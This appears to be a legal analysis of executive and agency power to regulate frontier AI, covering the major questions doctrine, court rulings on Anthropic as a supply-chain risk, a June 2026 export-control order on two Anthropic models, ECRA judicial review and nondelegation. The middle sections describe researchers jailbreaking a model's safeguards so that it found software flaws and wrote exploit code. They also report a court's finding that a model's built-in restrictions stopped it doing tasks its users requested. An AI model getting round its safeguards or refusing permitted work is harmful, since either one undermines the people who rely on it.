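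Even if his arithmetic is right, that does not give the government six votes, because Kagan and her two colleagues applied ordinary statutory interpretation to IEEPA and still ruled against the President. In a future case, the government would need at least two justices besides Kavanaugh and the two who joined him to accept its reading of the statute. Dreeben, who thinks the conservatives could reunite, notes that Roberts left room for an exception in cases that do not involve tariffs.

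### What the older cases support

Both sides rely on decisions that predate the modern doctrine. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize and run the mills. The Court ruled against him six to three. Truman relied on his own constitutional powers, not on a statute. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but the government admitted that it had not met the Act's conditions and called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

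Judges now cite Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown* more often than the majority opinion. He wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against Congress's will. Kavanaugh places the President's independent powers over security in the uncertain middle category. He also quotes a footnote in which Jackson accepted that Congress can delegate more freely in external affairs. But Jackson would have given the President the widest latitude to command military force against the outside world and no such latitude to use that power in a domestic labor dispute, which weakens the government's position in a domestic AI case.

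*Youngstown* is therefore a serious obstacle to any claim that the President's own powers cover AI training inside the United States. Steel was at least as closely tied to the war in Korea as frontier models are to national defense today, and the Court still ruled against Truman. The decision offers less guidance on how to read a broad statute, because Truman did not defend the seizure under one.

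The government's best precedent is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). As part of the settlement that ended the Iran hostage crisis, President Reagan suspended claims against Iran that Americans had brought in US courts. The Court held that IEEPA did not authorize the suspension but upheld it anyway, citing the "general tenor" of Congress's legislation and Congress's long acquiescence when Presidents settled such claims. That is much less than clear authorization, and Kavanaugh argued that the case would almost certainly have been decided differently under the major questions doctrine.

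The majority in the tariff case called *Dames & Moore* exceedingly narrow. Gorsuch explained it as a case of overlapping powers, because the President has some authority of his own to make agreements with foreign governments. That explanation fits the facts well, and it limits how far the case supports AI regulation. If the President agreed with China to cap the size of training runs and then imposed the cap on American developers, the government could at least point to a foreign agreement, but it could not show that Congress had for decades let Presidents control private computing without objecting.

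*Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin*, a 1976 decision on President Ford's fees on imported oil, supports Kavanaugh's view that general words can be enough in a security statute. But the law in that case had broader wording than IEEPA. It let the President take whatever action he deemed necessary once an investigation had found a threat to national security.

The Court in *Algonquin* also described its holding as limited and warned that the statute did not cover every action with a remote effect on imports. In 1980 a federal judge in Washington applied that warning to a gasoline fee of ten cents a gallon that President Carter had created under the same law. The judge blocked the fee because it would have fallen on domestic fuel as well as imported oil.

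### Domestic training and foreign sales

Suppose the Commerce Department forbids developers to sell customers in China access to frontier models, and separately requires a licence for anyone training such a model in Texas for American customers. Officials could defend both rules as ways to keep dangerous capabilities from an adversary, but the national security exception fits the ban on foreign sales much better.

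A ban on sales to China restricts dealings with another country, and the President could tighten or relax it during negotiations. Presidents have restricted foreign trade under broad statutes for more than two centuries. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would presumably not apply the doctrine. Gorsuch still might, because the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce, and he quotes a scholar who thinks the President has no independent power to regulate it directly. The government may not need an exception if it relies on a statute written for exports, as it did in the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models.

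The training licence is a harder case even on Kavanaugh's reasoning. He stressed that the tariffs did not apply to goods produced in America, but the licence would apply only to models produced there. He accepted that foreign affairs measures often have large effects at home. But the licence would itself restrict domestic activity, and any effect on a foreign government would be indirect.

The government could reply that its purpose is what matters, and that if spies might steal the finished model, controlling its training is arguably a way of controlling what reaches them. But almost any important industry could be described like this, including power grids and banks, as Gorsuch's examples of climate change and the pandemic also show. Kavanaugh voted against the government in the power plant case and in the OSHA vaccination case, so he evidently does not think a worldwide threat is enough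 to stop the doctrine from applying.

A better argument for the government is that Kavanaugh's exception covers national security as well as foreign policy, and a security measure can take effect at home. He relied on *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), which concerned the military's detention in the United States of an American citizen who had fought for the Taliban. The law passed after the September 11 attacks authorized "necessary and appropriate force" without mentioning detention, but Justice O'Connor, in the lead opinion, found the authorization clear because armies have always detained captured fighters. Licensing software developers has no comparable history as a part of war.

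Congress usually creates licensing systems expressly, which also weakens the claim that it wants to leave domestic technology to the President's discretion. It expressly created one even for nuclear power, probably the closest comparison to AI because it has obvious military uses and its materials are dangerous in the wrong hands.

Some AI measures, such as a ban on publishing model weights, fall between these two examples. People in any country can download weights within hours of publication, so the ban would limit foreign access, and the government would have a better claim to the exception than it would for a training licence. But American researchers and companies would lose access too, and a court might see the ban mainly as domestic regulation.

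The best domestic case for relaxing the requirement would be an order to shut down one model while a foreign state was using it to attack American networks. The President has some power of his own to defend the country, so even Gorsuch might apply the doctrine with less force. Dreeben warns that "wartime" is a malleable concept and that an administration could stretch it to claim more power. A court should therefore check that there is an actual attack and that the order ends when the attack does. A reporting duty above a compute threshold may not need the exception, because it probably doesn't raise a major question.

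### The rulings on Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. Aug. 27, 2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government's views on military AI. She also found that the government had denied the company due process, acted arbitrarily and violated the procurement statute it relied on, but she rejected the company's separation-of-powers claim.

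The retaliation finding does not bear on how much power an agency has over AI, because the First Amendment forbids retaliation even by an agency acting within its authority. The statutory finding is a little more informative. Lin accepted that the government is owed deference on national security, but she still checked whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, and held that it did not. According to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), Justice Department lawyers argued at a July hearing that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware. But that is true of every frontier developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable models. If opacity were enough, the Pentagon could have labelled any frontier developer a risk.

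A month later, on September 25, the government won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld a parallel exclusion under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. A dispute over its use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform as needed. Judge Henderson dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Krumins and Ligon (2026), in a piece also titled *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed it as ongoing in November.

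The D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that judges may accept a security judgment about an AI model when a statute directs an agency to make one. The ruling is weak support for using a general security statute to regulate developers. The 2018 law expressly lets an agency exclude a supplier, after a written finding that this is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The law covers only the agency's own purchases and the work contractors do for it, so Anthropic could keep training Claude and selling it to everyone else.

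## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further than the Pentagon and restricted who could use two Anthropic models at all. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which lets it require licences for exports of civilian technology with military uses. The order lasted eighteen days and effectively banned the models' deployment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

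### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable, the public version, had safeguards meant to block requests that could help an attacker. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive work.

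Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to jailbreak Fable, or get around its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report, and at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

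Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not say why the restrictions were necessary. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore applied to, for example, a French engineer working for Anthropic in California as well as a customer in Paris.

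Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut them down for everyone that night. Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. He kept the controls on Fable and reserved the right to change the terms again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported. On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable came back the next day.

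### How the two sides described the risk

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks claimed the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

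Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the same demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

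If those tests are right, this jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But officials may have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what else a jailbroken Fable could do, since Mythos is the same model without most of its safeguards. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. That justification also applies to other developers, yet Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable abilities.

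Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). He said Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested Fable's original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an evaluation that would reconcile these statements.

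### The two provisions Lutnick cited

The order was an is-informed letter, a notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce uses these letters fairly often, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

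The order was lawful only if the models were items Commerce can control, some provision supported a licence requirement, and giving a person access counted as an export.

Commerce can control "technology", which ECRA defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A blueprint for a missile part is technology because someone needs it to make the part. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary. The obvious candidate would be software for cyberattacks. The export regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and can hardly refer to systems like Claude.

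Lutnick based the licence requirement on two provisions. One was 50 U.S.C. § 4817, the part of ECRA on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Subsection (b)(1) directs Commerce to control the export of these technologies and allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export requires a licence. This strongly supports the government, because Congress described the kind of letter that Lutnick sent.

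But subsection (b)(1) covers technology identified under subsection (a), which requires an interagency process with a period for public comment. That process must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would keep it from spreading. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick from two House Democrats and two Republicans, asks whether Commerce followed the required process. Kessler later testified that no interagency review took place and that an is-informed letter does not require one.

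Kessler may be right about is-informed letters in general, but § 4817 has its own requirements. The government could answer that in 2018 Commerce invited public comment on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. But Commerce never followed up with a general control on AI models, and listing AI as a possibility falls short of a finding about Fable.

The other provision was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence for any controlled item if there is an unacceptable risk of it reaching the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The rule applies whether or not a technology is emerging, so it avoids the problem with the interagency process. A model that can break into computer networks is also plainly useful to a spy agency.

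The problem is the order's reach, because Lutnick required a licence for Canadians and Germans as well as for anyone connected to Chinese intelligence. The government's best reply is that § 744.22 also covers diversion, where a harmless buyer passes an item on. A Chinese agency could open an account through a company in Canada, which is a real risk for an online service. But if a general risk of diversion justified a worldwide licence requirement, the regulation's list of countries would no longer limit anything.

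### Earlier controls on models and their weights

Commerce had controlled very little AI software before 2026. Most of the controls relevant to AI covered chips and other hardware. In 2020 Commerce required licences for certain programs that analyze satellite images. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the controls on AI software as narrow and aimed at niche products, and argues that broader ones would mostly have been ineffective.

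The main exception was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It limited how many advanced chips many countries could buy. It also added the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Commerce Control List, which lists items that need a licence for particular destinations. The rule therefore combined a compute threshold with licensing, but only for exports.

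On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

The Diffusion Rule would have given Commerce a much firmer basis for controlling the weights of Fable and Mythos. It might not have helped Commerce restrict ordinary users' access, because it covered the weights and not use of a running model. Customers of an online model never receive the weights, which stay on servers the developer controls.

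### Whether answering a prompt releases a model

ECRA defines "export" to include both sending an item out of the United States and the "release or transfer" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. A company in Ohio that shows controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer in its office needs whatever licence it would need to send them to India.

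Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* attributes Commerce's authority over deemed exports to Congress's acquiescence in a long-standing practice. The government's position is stronger than that, because Congress wrote the concept into the 2018 definition of "export." The serious dispute is over what counts as a release.

Under the export regulations, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives technology or source code in a spoken or written exchange. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology the person never sees. According to Mayer Brown, three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies have relied widely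 on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

A foreign national who asks Fable to summarize a contract receives a summary but learns nothing about the weights or code that produced it. Under the ordinary meaning of "release", Anthropic has released the summary but not the model.

The government could argue that answers do reveal the model if someone collects enough of them. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. Harvard Law Review offers a good rebuttal, which is that the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs. With effort, engineers can often recover something like the source code from object code. If that possibility does not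 make sharing object code a release, the risk of distillation should not make answering a prompt one, especially since few users are trying to copy Fable.

In a more promising argument, Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer could count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as a tool for attacking computer networks. If Fable sent working attack code to a customer abroad, Anthropic might well have exported something that requires a licence. This theory would support a rule against sending such answers to foreign users. It does much less to justify Lutnick's order, which named the models rather than any kind of output and also stopped foreign users from getting help with a contract or a spreadsheet.

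Commerce could defend the wider order as a precaution, because nobody can know in advance which answers will be dangerous. That defence depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards work, which is what the two sides disputed.

The strength of the government's case therefore depends on what Anthropic would have been providing and to whom. The predictions below assume that the model itself counts as controlled technology.

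| Transaction | Is it an export of the model? |
|---|---|
| Sending the weights to a server abroad | Yes |
| Giving a foreign employee in the United States access to the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Answering a prompt from someone abroad | Doubtful |
| Answering a prompt from a foreign national in the United States | Probably not |

The government's broad reading of "release" also creates a problem for its own order. The regulations exempt software and information that a company has published, including through subscriptions available to anyone. Fable was exported only if using it means receiving the model, and in that case Anthropic could argue that it had published Fable by releasing it to hundreds of millions of people. The exemption would not apply to Mythos, which only selected partners could use.

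Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but mainly in contrast to the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, and he wrote before the text of the letter became public. He also thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. The Harvard Law Review, which had seen the text, found the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Both regard access to the weights as the government's strongest ground, but only a small part of the order, the part about Anthropic's foreign employees, depended on it.

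A narrower order could have avoided the dispute over releases. ECRA also lets Commerce control what Americans do to support certain foreign weapons and intelligence activities, even when they export nothing. Commerce could probably have used this power to bar Anthropic from serving foreign military-intelligence agencies or their front companies.

### Applying the major questions doctrine to the order

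A court would consider the whole power that Commerce claimed, not just the eighteen-day shutdown of two models, which was small compared with the Clean Power Plan. If answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, Commerce could require a licence for every frontier model offered online, because every leading developer has foreign users. A developer that wanted to serve only Americans would have to check each customer's nationality. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to any company selling cloud products that use AI. The claimed power would then come close to general licensing, which is almost certainly a major question.

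The history also looks bad for the government. Commerce had never controlled access to a model, and for years it had told companies that remote use of software was not an export. The FDA's long record of disclaiming authority over tobacco hurt it similarly. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology but was still pending in June. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thought Commerce lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has.

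ECRA's text nevertheless supports the government much better than the statutes in the tariff and power plant cases did. Congress passed it in 2018 mainly to license exports, so Commerce was not relying on an obscure clause in an old law. The statute mentions emerging technologies, national security and transfers to foreigners inside the United States. Cremean writes that its drafters deliberately used broad language so that agencies could respond to new technologies, with China particularly in mind. ECRA also contains a residual power to take any other action necessary to carry it out, although such a clause rarely persuades a court that Congress meant to grant a major power.

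ECRA clearly authorizes Commerce to license exports of sensitive technology, so even Gorsuch would probably accept that Commerce can control exports of a frontier model's weights. But the statute does not clearly make the use of an online service an export. A judge who applied the major questions doctrine would have good reason to rule against the part of the order that covers such use.

Several justices might not apply the major questions doctrine to the order, since Kavanaugh and two others would exempt foreign affairs. That exemption fits a ban on serving customers in China reasonably well. It fits less well when the user and the model are both inside the United States, where a deemed export could still take place, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out.

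The major questions doctrine might not change the result. A court using Kagan's method would start with the word "release", the structure of the statute and Commerce's past practice, and all three suggest that a chatbot's ordinary answer is not a release of the chatbot. If a court could decide the best reading of the law for itself, the government would probably lose on controlling access to the models but win on controlling their weights.

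### The limits on judicial review of ECRA orders

A court may not be able to decide the best reading, because section 4821(a) of ECRA exempts Commerce's work under the statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on public comment and judicial review. One of the exempted sections requires courts to decide all relevant questions of law, and it was the main basis for *Loper Bright*.

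FedEx carries about 15 million packages a day and cannot easily know what is in them. Commerce accused it of 53 violations for moving aircraft parts and other equipment to restricted recipients in France and Pakistan, and FedEx settled for $500,000. It then sued, arguing that ECRA did not allow Commerce to punish a carrier for unknowingly helping with an illegal export.

In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, the government argued that § 4821(a) barred the whole suit. Bates (2020) disagreed, because courts were hearing claims that officials had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond their powers, long before the APA existed. But he found no violation clear enough for the claim to succeed and dismissed the case.

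The D.C. Circuit affirmed. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, Millett (2022) wrote that a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary legal mistake is not enough, and the agency's reading of the statute must be "utterly unreasonable". FedEx had asked for a standard closer to *Chevron*, but the court refused. A company challenging an ECRA order therefore gets less judicial review than companies challenging other agencies got before *Loper Bright*. Millett called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a comparison the Supreme Court also used in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

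Another challenge failed the same month. Commerce had restricted exports to a textile company with a mill in Xinjiang, citing China's treatment of the Uyghurs, and the company argued that ECRA does not allow restrictions based on human rights. Katsas (2022), who later wrote the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic, upheld a refusal to block the restriction. Moloney (2025) supports BIS's authority to protect national security but concedes that the agency's restrictions on foreign parties often lack transparency, take a long time and face little judicial review.

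This standard leaves almost no room for the major questions doctrine. Under the doctrine, the government must show that Congress clearly granted a power, but under the *FedEx* test the challenger must show that Congress clearly forbade its use. Congress has done neither for most doubtful claims of power. A challenger could argue that the doctrine comes from the Constitution, as Gorsuch does, and that § 4821(a) does not bar constitutional claims. But the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

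Anthropic would still have had a better case than FedEx. In FedEx's case, Commerce's rule on helping with illegal exports was older than ECRA, Congress used the same wording in the statute, and the Department had long interpreted the rule consistently. With Fable, the Department's past practice would have supported Anthropic. ECRA also preserved the "determinations" and "other forms of administrative action" in effect in August 2018 until someone changed them, and a challenger could argue that these included the advisory opinions on remote access. Commerce would reply that the June letter changed them, at least for Anthropic.

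The strongest claim would probably be under § 4817, because a requirement to identify a technology through a particular process looks like a clear and mandatory limit. But Commerce could rely instead on the military-intelligence regulation. A judge in Washington who doubted that a chatbot's answer is an export might still conclude that the government's reading was not utterly unreasonable, particularly since Millett also gave Commerce substantial deference on national security.

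### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company filed suit in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. Legion described the harm to its business as "existential", saying it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors.

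Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA.

Section 4821(a) is an obstacle to the APA claim, and *FedEx* binds the court where Legion sued. The IEEPA claim relies on that statute's exemption for informational materials, which Legion says covers Fable and its answers. The argument has some force on its own, but Lutnick relied on ECRA, which has no identical exemption. The remaining claim is that the order exceeded ECRA. Legion could support it with the arguments about releases and remote access, but would have to meet the *FedEx* standard.

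Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, and no ruling on Legion's claims appears to have been published. The withdrawal removed any need for an injunction and gave the government a strong argument that the case was moot because no live dispute remained. Legion could answer that officials cannot escape a lawsuit by stopping the challenged conduct if they remain free to resume it. Lutnick had expressly kept the power to adjust the controls on Mythos when he eased them.

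### What Commerce can still do

When Kessler testified in mid-July, Commerce had not adopted a general rule on access to models. He said he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases and described the President's voluntary framework as the current approach. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the framework. Further orders could be hard for outsiders to detect because is-informed letters are private. Commerce did not publish the June order, which became known through press reports and Anthropic's announcement.

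Commerce could get a firmer legal basis by writing a public control. Mayer Brown suggests using the temporary category on the Commerce Control List that Commerce used for the satellite-image software in 2020. Such a control could specify which abilities make a model dangerous and apply to every developer whose model has them. This would address the complaint that the government singled out Anthropic and make clear what item Commerce was controlling. But a regulation cannot expand the authority the statute gives Commerce, so Commerce would still need to persuade a court that using a model over the internet is an export, or wait for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

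## How much power Congress may hand to an agency

If Congress passed a law that plainly let Commerce control access to frontier models, a developer could no longer argue that Congress had not given Commerce that power, but it could still argue under the nondelegation doctrine that the Constitution does not allow Congress to give away so much power. Such claims rarely succeed: the Supreme Court has struck down delegations to the executive branch on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935, and it rejected another claim in June 2025.

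### The intelligible principle

The argument for the nondelegation doctrine is that the people, through Article I of the Constitution, gave all federal legislative power to Congress, so Congress has no right to pass it on. Justice Gorsuch adds practical reasons. A bill needs majorities in two houses whose members answer to different voters, and either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. This makes laws hard to pass and lets voters know whom to blame for them. If officials could write the laws instead, legislators could take credit for tackling a problem and blame the officials for the solution.

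But no law can settle every case in advance, so the officials who carry it out must use some judgment. The justices agree on both points but disagree about how much judgment is too much, which Justice Scalia called "a question of degree".

The modern test comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). A 1922 law set tariffs and let the President raise or lower them by up to 50% to equalize production costs in the United States and competing countries. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued. The Court unanimously upheld the law. Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress may delegate if it lays down "an intelligible principle" for the official to follow. Here the principle was to equalize costs, and the President had to find out how far they differed.

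In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court said that a statute generally satisfies this test if it makes clear what policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. The standards should also be definite enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has followed them. Congress has to give more guidance when it grants more power, so it must give more for a rule that affects the whole economy than for a technical definition.

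### The two cases of 1935

Both cases concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which Congress passed to help the economy recover from the Depression.

In *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, oil companies challenged a statutory provision that let the President ban interstate shipments of "hot oil", or oil produced above state quotas. The subject was narrow, and the President had little to decide except whether to impose the ban. But the provision did not say when he should impose it or what he should consider. Eight justices held that Congress had set no policy for him to follow.

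*Schechter Poultry v. United States* involved far more power. Another section of the act let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for entire industries, and breaking a code was a crime. A group of New York poultry butchers wrote the code for their own trade. One rule often made it illegal to let customers choose their chickens. A jury convicted the Schechters of selling one "unfit" chicken and of several other offences. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the convictions because the act gave the President only general aims, such as rehabilitating industry. Justice Cardozo called the system "delegation running riot", although he had dissented in the oil case.

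### Broad standards the Court has upheld

Congress wrote its next round of New Deal laws more carefully, and the Court became more tolerant. In 1943 it let the FCC license broadcasters according to the "public interest", and in 1944 it let another agency set "just and reasonable" prices for natural gas. The Court has given these broad phrases meaning by looking to the rest of the statute and its purpose. Gorsuch accepts some of these results because, in his view, "public interest" means something when an agency has to divide a limited number of radio frequencies, and "just and reasonable" has a long legal history in the pricing of monopolies. He objects when Congress uses the same phrases in a field where they have no settled meaning.

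*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) shows how lenient the test can be. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set air quality standards at a level "requisite to protect the public health". In 1997 the agency tightened its limits for ozone and fine particles, and the trucking industry sued. An appeals court ruled against the EPA. The judges reasoned that ozone may do some harm at any concentration, so the agency had to decide how much harm to accept, and that the statute gave no guidance on how to decide.

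The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. Justice Scalia wrote that "requisite" means neither lower nor higher than necessary, and that the Court had never required Congress to say how much harm is too much. He also rejected the appeals court's suggestion that the EPA could save the statute by limiting its own discretion, because an agency can't fix an unlawful grant of legislative power by choosing to use less of it.

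Scalia's definition leaves the EPA considerable discretion. If no level of ozone is perfectly safe, a limit that is neither higher nor lower than necessary depends on which harms the EPA is trying to prevent. The agency therefore made a policy choice worth billions of dollars, and the Court allowed it because Congress had set the goal.

### Gorsuch's alternative

Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, proposed a stricter approach in his dissent in the Supreme Court case *Gundy v. United States* (2019). A 2006 law required sex offenders to register with the authorities. Congress had not agreed on what to do about the roughly 500,000 people convicted before the law passed, so it let the Attorney General "specify the applicability" of the requirements to them. One Attorney General waited six months, then applied all the requirements to these offenders. A later one told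 states to register only those who committed a new felony. Herman Gundy, convicted in 2005, faced up to ten more years in prison for failing to register.

Gorsuch would let Congress delegate in three situations:

- Congress makes the policy decision and lets officials fill in the details. In 1897, for example, the Court let a tax official design the stamps for margarine packages.
- Congress makes a rule depend on a fact and lets officials find out whether it is true. Congress allowed the building of the Brooklyn Bridge on condition that the Secretary of War found it would not obstruct ships on the East River.
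- Congress gives officials discretion over something that already falls within executive power, such as aspects of military discipline and foreign affairs.

Gorsuch argues that Taft meant "intelligible principle" only as a summary of these older tests. The tariff law of 1922 arguably satisfied them, since Congress had chosen the policy and the President calculated the costs. Gorsuch says lawyers largely ignored the phrase until the late 1940s, when they began using it to defend laws that would have failed the older tests. He wants judges to ask whether the statute assigns officials only the task of finding facts, whether it names those facts and the criteria for judging them, and, most importantly, whether Congress made the policy judgments.

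Gundy lost by five votes to three, and Justice Kavanaugh did not take part. Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, read the law to mean that the Attorney General had to register the earlier offenders as soon as feasible, which left him discretion only over the timing. Justice Alito, who cast the fifth vote, said he would support reconsidering the Court's approach if a majority were willing, but that without one it would be "freakish" to single out this law.

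### Objections to a stricter test

One objection is that judges could not apply Gorsuch's test consistently. They could disagree about the ozone standard, for example. One judge might call the exact limit a detail, since Congress chose the goal of protecting health. Another might say that no scientific finding can establish how many asthma attacks are acceptable, so Congress left the policy decision to the EPA. Gorsuch admits that it can be hard to tell what counts as a detail, but replies that the Court enforces other difficult boundaries between the branches, for example by stopping Presidents from vetoing individual items in a spending bill.

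Judges would also have to decide what to do about existing law. Kagan wrote in *Gundy* that if the sex offender provision was unconstitutional, "then most of Government is unconstitutional", because Congress routinely tells agencies to do what is feasible or appropriate. That is somewhat exaggerated, since Gorsuch would uphold many statutes because they leave the agency only details to fill in or facts to find. But dozens of major regulatory programs rest on phrases no more precise than the one in *Whitman*, and companies would challenge them all.

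Critics of a stricter test also point to early American history. In his concurrence in *Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh lists delegations from the first decade of Congress. A 1790 law let officials grant a patent if they considered the invention "sufficiently useful and important". Another law that year let officials license "any proper person" to trade with Native American tribes, under rules the President would write. In 1798 Congress let tax commissioners revise property valuations as seemed "just and equitable" to them.

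Gorsuch answers that patents and military pensions did not involve traditionally legislative functions, and that Congress itself had capped the 1798 tax at $2 million and divided it among the states. He could probably add that trade with the tribes resembled foreign affairs. Each of these answers is reasonable, but he needs many of them. The early laws are still limited evidence for modern regulation, because the federal government then regulated private conduct in far fewer areas, as Kavanaugh acknowledges.

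### *FCC v. Consumers' Research*

The Court had a chance to tighten the doctrine in June 2025. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals, a policy known as universal service. Every quarter the FCC sets a percentage called the contribution factor:

contribution factor = projected cost of the programs ÷ projected revenue of the companies.

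If the programs will cost $2 billion and the companies expect $8 billion in revenue, the factor is 25%, and a company with $100 million in revenue pays $25 million. The company can pass the charge on to its customers. The statute sets no rate or cap, but requires the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" to support universal service.

Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, challenged the 25.2% factor for the first quarter of 2022. It won in the Fifth Circuit but lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court on June 27, 2025. Kagan wrote the opinion, which Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson joined.

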